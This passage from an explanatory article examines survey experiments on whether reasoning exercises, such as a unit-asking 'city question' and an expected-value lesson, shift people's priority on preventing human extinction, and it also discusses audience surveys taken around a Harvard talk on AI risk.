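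Moral values that don't depend on consequences could also matter. Someone might think, for example, that a government's first duty is to its poorest citizens, even if doing something else would have higher expected value. "Beliefs about the End of Humanity" says that such values probably influence people's judgments, and that people's stated beliefs may not fully match the ones that drive their priorities.

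They also note that they asked about extinction in general, giving only examples of possible causes, and that people might answer differently about a single cause. "Reducing risks of human extinction" is a much vaguer goal than "reducing homelessness", and it's harder to imagine what a government would do about it. Preventing an engineered pandemic might well rank higher, partly because the same measures could stop pandemics that kill far fewer people.

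## Can reasoning exercises change people's priorities?

Coleman and colleagues tested in two experiments whether people give extinction prevention a higher priority after a reasoning exercise. In Study 3, an extra question roughly halved the required likelihood. In Study 4, people who took a short lesson gave likelihood estimates less than half as high as those of people who didn't. Prioritization scores barely differed between the groups in either experiment. This is some evidence that people don't work out their priorities from these numbers, but weaker evidence than the abstract's phrase "relatively fixed" suggests.

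### The city question

Study 3 had four steps:

1. One group imagined a risk that, if it came about, would certainly kill everyone in a city of one million people this century. They gave the lowest chance of this that would make reducing the risk society's very highest priority. The control group skipped this question.
2. Both groups answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. This answer is the required likelihood.
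3. Both groups said how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and each of five current issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The average of these five answers is the prioritization score, from −3 (favour the current issue) to +3 (favour reducing extinction risk).
4. Both groups estimated how likely extinction is this century.

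The researchers expected that people who had just thought about a city would notice how much larger the stakes are for the whole world, and so would accept a lower likelihood as sufficient.

| | Control group | City question first |
|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 20% | 9.5% |
| Mean required likelihood | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate | 75.1% | 62.7% |
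| Average prioritization score | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The city question lowered the required likelihood (p < 0.001), and more people's answers implied that extinction is already likely enough for its prevention to come first. But the small difference in prioritization scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't base their priorities mainly on how likely they think extinction is and how likely they say it would have to be. If they did, lowering the required likelihood should have raised the priority they gave to prevention, at least a little.

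A fall from 20% to 9.5% sounds large, but it is tiny compared with the difference in stakes. The world has about eight billion people, 8,000 times as many as the city. If only the expected number of deaths matters, and both risks are equally easy to reduce, the required likelihood for the world should be 8,000 times lower than for the city. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should then answer:

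100% ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125%

The median of 9.5% is 760 times higher than this. People could consistently give a higher figure for the world if they think that even the certain loss of a city shouldn't come before everything else. But a 9.5% chance of extinction amounts to 760 million expected deaths, and it is hard to think of a current problem that would outrank that. Anyone who also counts future generations should require an even lower likelihood. So even after the exercise, most participants were far from reasoning in proportion to the number of deaths.

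### Where the city question comes from

The city question is a version of unit asking, a fundraising technique that Hsee, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Unit Asking* (2013) to deal with scope insensitivity. People are scope insensitive when the value they put on solving a problem doesn't grow in proportion to its size. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* discusses one explanation, which is that people respond to suffering through their feelings, and images and stories affect feelings much more than numbers do.

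In one of the original experiments, people considered donating towards Christmas gifts for 20 schoolchildren. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, those who only decided how much to give all 20 offered about $18 on average, while those who first said what they would give to one child offered about $49 for the group. The technique also raised donations in two real fundraisers, by about 90% among employees of a Chinese company and by more than 500% among wealthy business students.

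The effect seems real, but it may be smaller than the original Christmas-gift experiment found. In *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, Simmons (2013) repeated the experiment twice and found effects about a quarter and just over half as large, measured in standard deviations. The smaller effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

It is less clear that unit asking makes people sensitive to scale. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tested this in four studies of donations with 2,045 participants in total. People who first answered the question about one person offered more, but the amount didn't rise with the size of the group. The researchers describe the effect as a one-off boost. In a fifth study, which asked people to value a benefit instead of making a donation, people were sensitive to scale however the question was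 asked. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, also from 2023, concludes that researchers haven't established when the technique makes people more sensitive to scale and when it fails.

Results from the donation studies, which Caviola also co-authored, suggest another way to read Study 3 of "Beliefs about the End of Humanity". Someone who has just answered 20% for a city may feel that the answer for the world should be lower, and write 10%. The two answers are consistent, but the person's view of extinction may not have changed. If many participants did this, there was little reason to expect their priorities to change.

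### A lesson in expected value

In Study 4, Coleman and colleagues tried to teach the reasoning directly. One group took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on how to estimate an event's likelihood and the harm it would do, then multiply the two. One example was a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepares. If, say, the chance of an eruption were 1% and it would kill 5,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. Precautions could then be worth taking even though the volcano probably wouldn't erupt.

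Participants also worked through three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4% got at least two right. The researchers then told them to apply expected value reasoning to the rest of the survey. The control group answered the questions without the lesson.

| | Control group | Lesson first |
|---|---|---|
| Median likelihood estimate | 12% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Share whose required likelihood was above their own estimate | 60.9% | 77.0% |
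| Average prioritization score | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The lesson didn't measurably change the required likelihood (p = 0.46) or the prioritization score (p = 0.95), but it lowered people's estimates of how likely extinction is (p < 0.001). As a result, more people's answers implied that extinction isn't likely enough to come first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The lesson in multiplication may have made extinction seem less likely because examples like the volcano gave people a better feel for small probabilities. Something similar may have happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where estimates fell sharply after people saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. The trained group's median of 5% is the usual American answer, the same as in Studies 1a and 2, so the control group is the unusual one. Both groups read a list of possible causes (nuclear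 war, asteroids, advanced AI and engineered pandemics), which may have made extinction easier to imagine, but the list alone wouldn't explain why their answers differed.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the control group had no comparable task. Any difference between the groups could come from reasoning about expected value, or just from spending a quarter of an hour on careful calculations. Giving the control group an unrelated numeracy lesson would have helped to separate these explanations.

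Coleman and colleagues offer three explanations for the unchanged priorities:

- participants understood the lesson but didn't know how to apply it to extinction
- people already reason roughly in line with expected value, so the lesson taught them nothing new
- people's priorities are relatively fixed, and asking them to reason from their other beliefs doesn't easily change them

It seems quite likely that participants failed to apply the lesson. They could do the practice problems, but the lesson should have most directly affected the required likelihood, and this hardly differed between the groups, even though a 20% chance of extinction still means 1.6 billion expected deaths.

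The idea that people already approximate expected value is harder to defend, because the median required likelihood for the world in Study 3 was hundreds of times higher than the calculation allows.

The trained group unexpectedly thought extinction was much less likely, yet it didn't give prevention a lower priority. This is the best evidence in Study 4 for fixed priorities, because priorities that followed likelihood estimates should have fallen too. The lesson could also have made people take the stakes more seriously, offsetting the effect of the lower estimates. But that should have lowered the required likelihood as well, and there is little sign that it did.

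### Are priorities "relatively fixed"?

The phrase "relatively fixed" covers two claims. One is that these particular exercises don't change priorities by much, and the experiments support it fairly well. The other is that people's priorities are stable and don't depend much on their beliefs about extinction. The evidence for this is much weaker.

Study 3 could not have detected a modest effect. Assuming two groups of 500, the published means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.28 for the difference in prioritization scores. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with an increase of a quarter of a point on a scale from −3 to +3.

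How large an effect should one expect? The share of people whose required likelihood was above their own estimate was 12.4 percentage points lower in the group that answered the city question. Suppose that only the people who crossed their own threshold changed their priorities, and that each of them moved up by one full point. The group's average would rise by:

0.124 × 1 = 0.12 points

The observed difference was 0.10. That is about what one would expect if people who crossed their threshold each responded by a little less than a point, but it could also easily occur if nobody responded at all. By the same rough calculation, an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.12 only about one time in four, and detecting it four times in five would take around 4,400 participants.

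This is somewhat generous to the view that beliefs matter. Many people presumably lowered their required likelihood, but not below their own estimate. If priorities depend on the gap between the two, these people's priorities should have shifted as well. The experiment does make a large effect unlikely. If everyone who crossed the threshold had shifted their priorities by two points, the study would have had about a three in four chance of detecting it.

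The two control groups are a bigger problem for the idea that priorities are fixed. Both were Americans on Prolific who had done no reasoning exercise, and they answered questions about the same five issues, two months apart, on what the article describes as the same scale. Yet the average score was +0.54 in Study 3 and −0.68 in Study 4. The 1.22-point gap is about twelve times the difference between the groups in Study 3, and far too large to be due to chance.

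Coleman and colleagues don't discuss the gap, but differences between the studies' methods might explain it. Participants in Study 3 chose their priorities just after imagining a risk that would certainly kill everyone, and the question described extinction as "the entire human population being killed". In Study 4, people first estimated how likely extinction is, and the priority question named possible causes without spelling out the result. If differences like these moved the average by more than a point, people's priorities are quite easy to change, though not with these exercises.

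A coding difference could also explain it, if one study recorded the scale in reverse. Flipping the sign in Study 3 would put its control group at −0.54, close to the −0.68 in Study 4. The 0.10 difference would then point towards a slightly lower priority after the city question. Nothing in the article indicates this happened, but anyone can check the authors' posted data.

Question wording also seems to explain why Americans in Schubert and colleagues' survey gave extinction a higher priority than those in Study 2. People with fixed priorities should answer more consistently than this.

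Both experiments changed the percentages that people wrote down, but it is uncertain whether they changed what people believed. Someone who thinks extinction is "unlikely but possible" might write 12% one day and 5% after a lesson that used small numbers, and mean the same thing both times. If people's beliefs stayed the same, that could explain why their priorities did too.

The article's cautiously worded discussion section, which leaves open the possibility that beliefs play a part, therefore summarizes the two experiments better than the line in the abstract.

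### What happened after a talk at Harvard

Neither experiment gave people new reasons to think that extinction is likely or preventable. A public talk at Harvard in March 2026 did try to persuade its audience of the danger from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

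About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

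The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85% (p = 0.004). In a group of 89, that is two more people who agreed and eleven more who agreed strongly. A talk can apparently raise both people's estimates of the risk and their support for reducing it, which fits the idea that priorities partly follow beliefs. But Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people whose estimates rose also became more supportive.

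The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about AI and extinction, and their estimates were high before it began. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. There was no control group that heard a different talk, and Soares, the speaker, was also an author of the survey. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the survey was anonymous. They answered straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted.

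Even a lasting change in the general public wouldn't contradict Studies 3 and 4, because the Harvard question was much easier to agree with. Participants only had to say whether reducing the risk should be *a* global priority, along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. A person can strongly agree and still put healthcare, poverty and education first. The prioritization score in Studies 3 and 4 comes from direct choices between extinction and other issues, which the Harvard participants didn't have to make.
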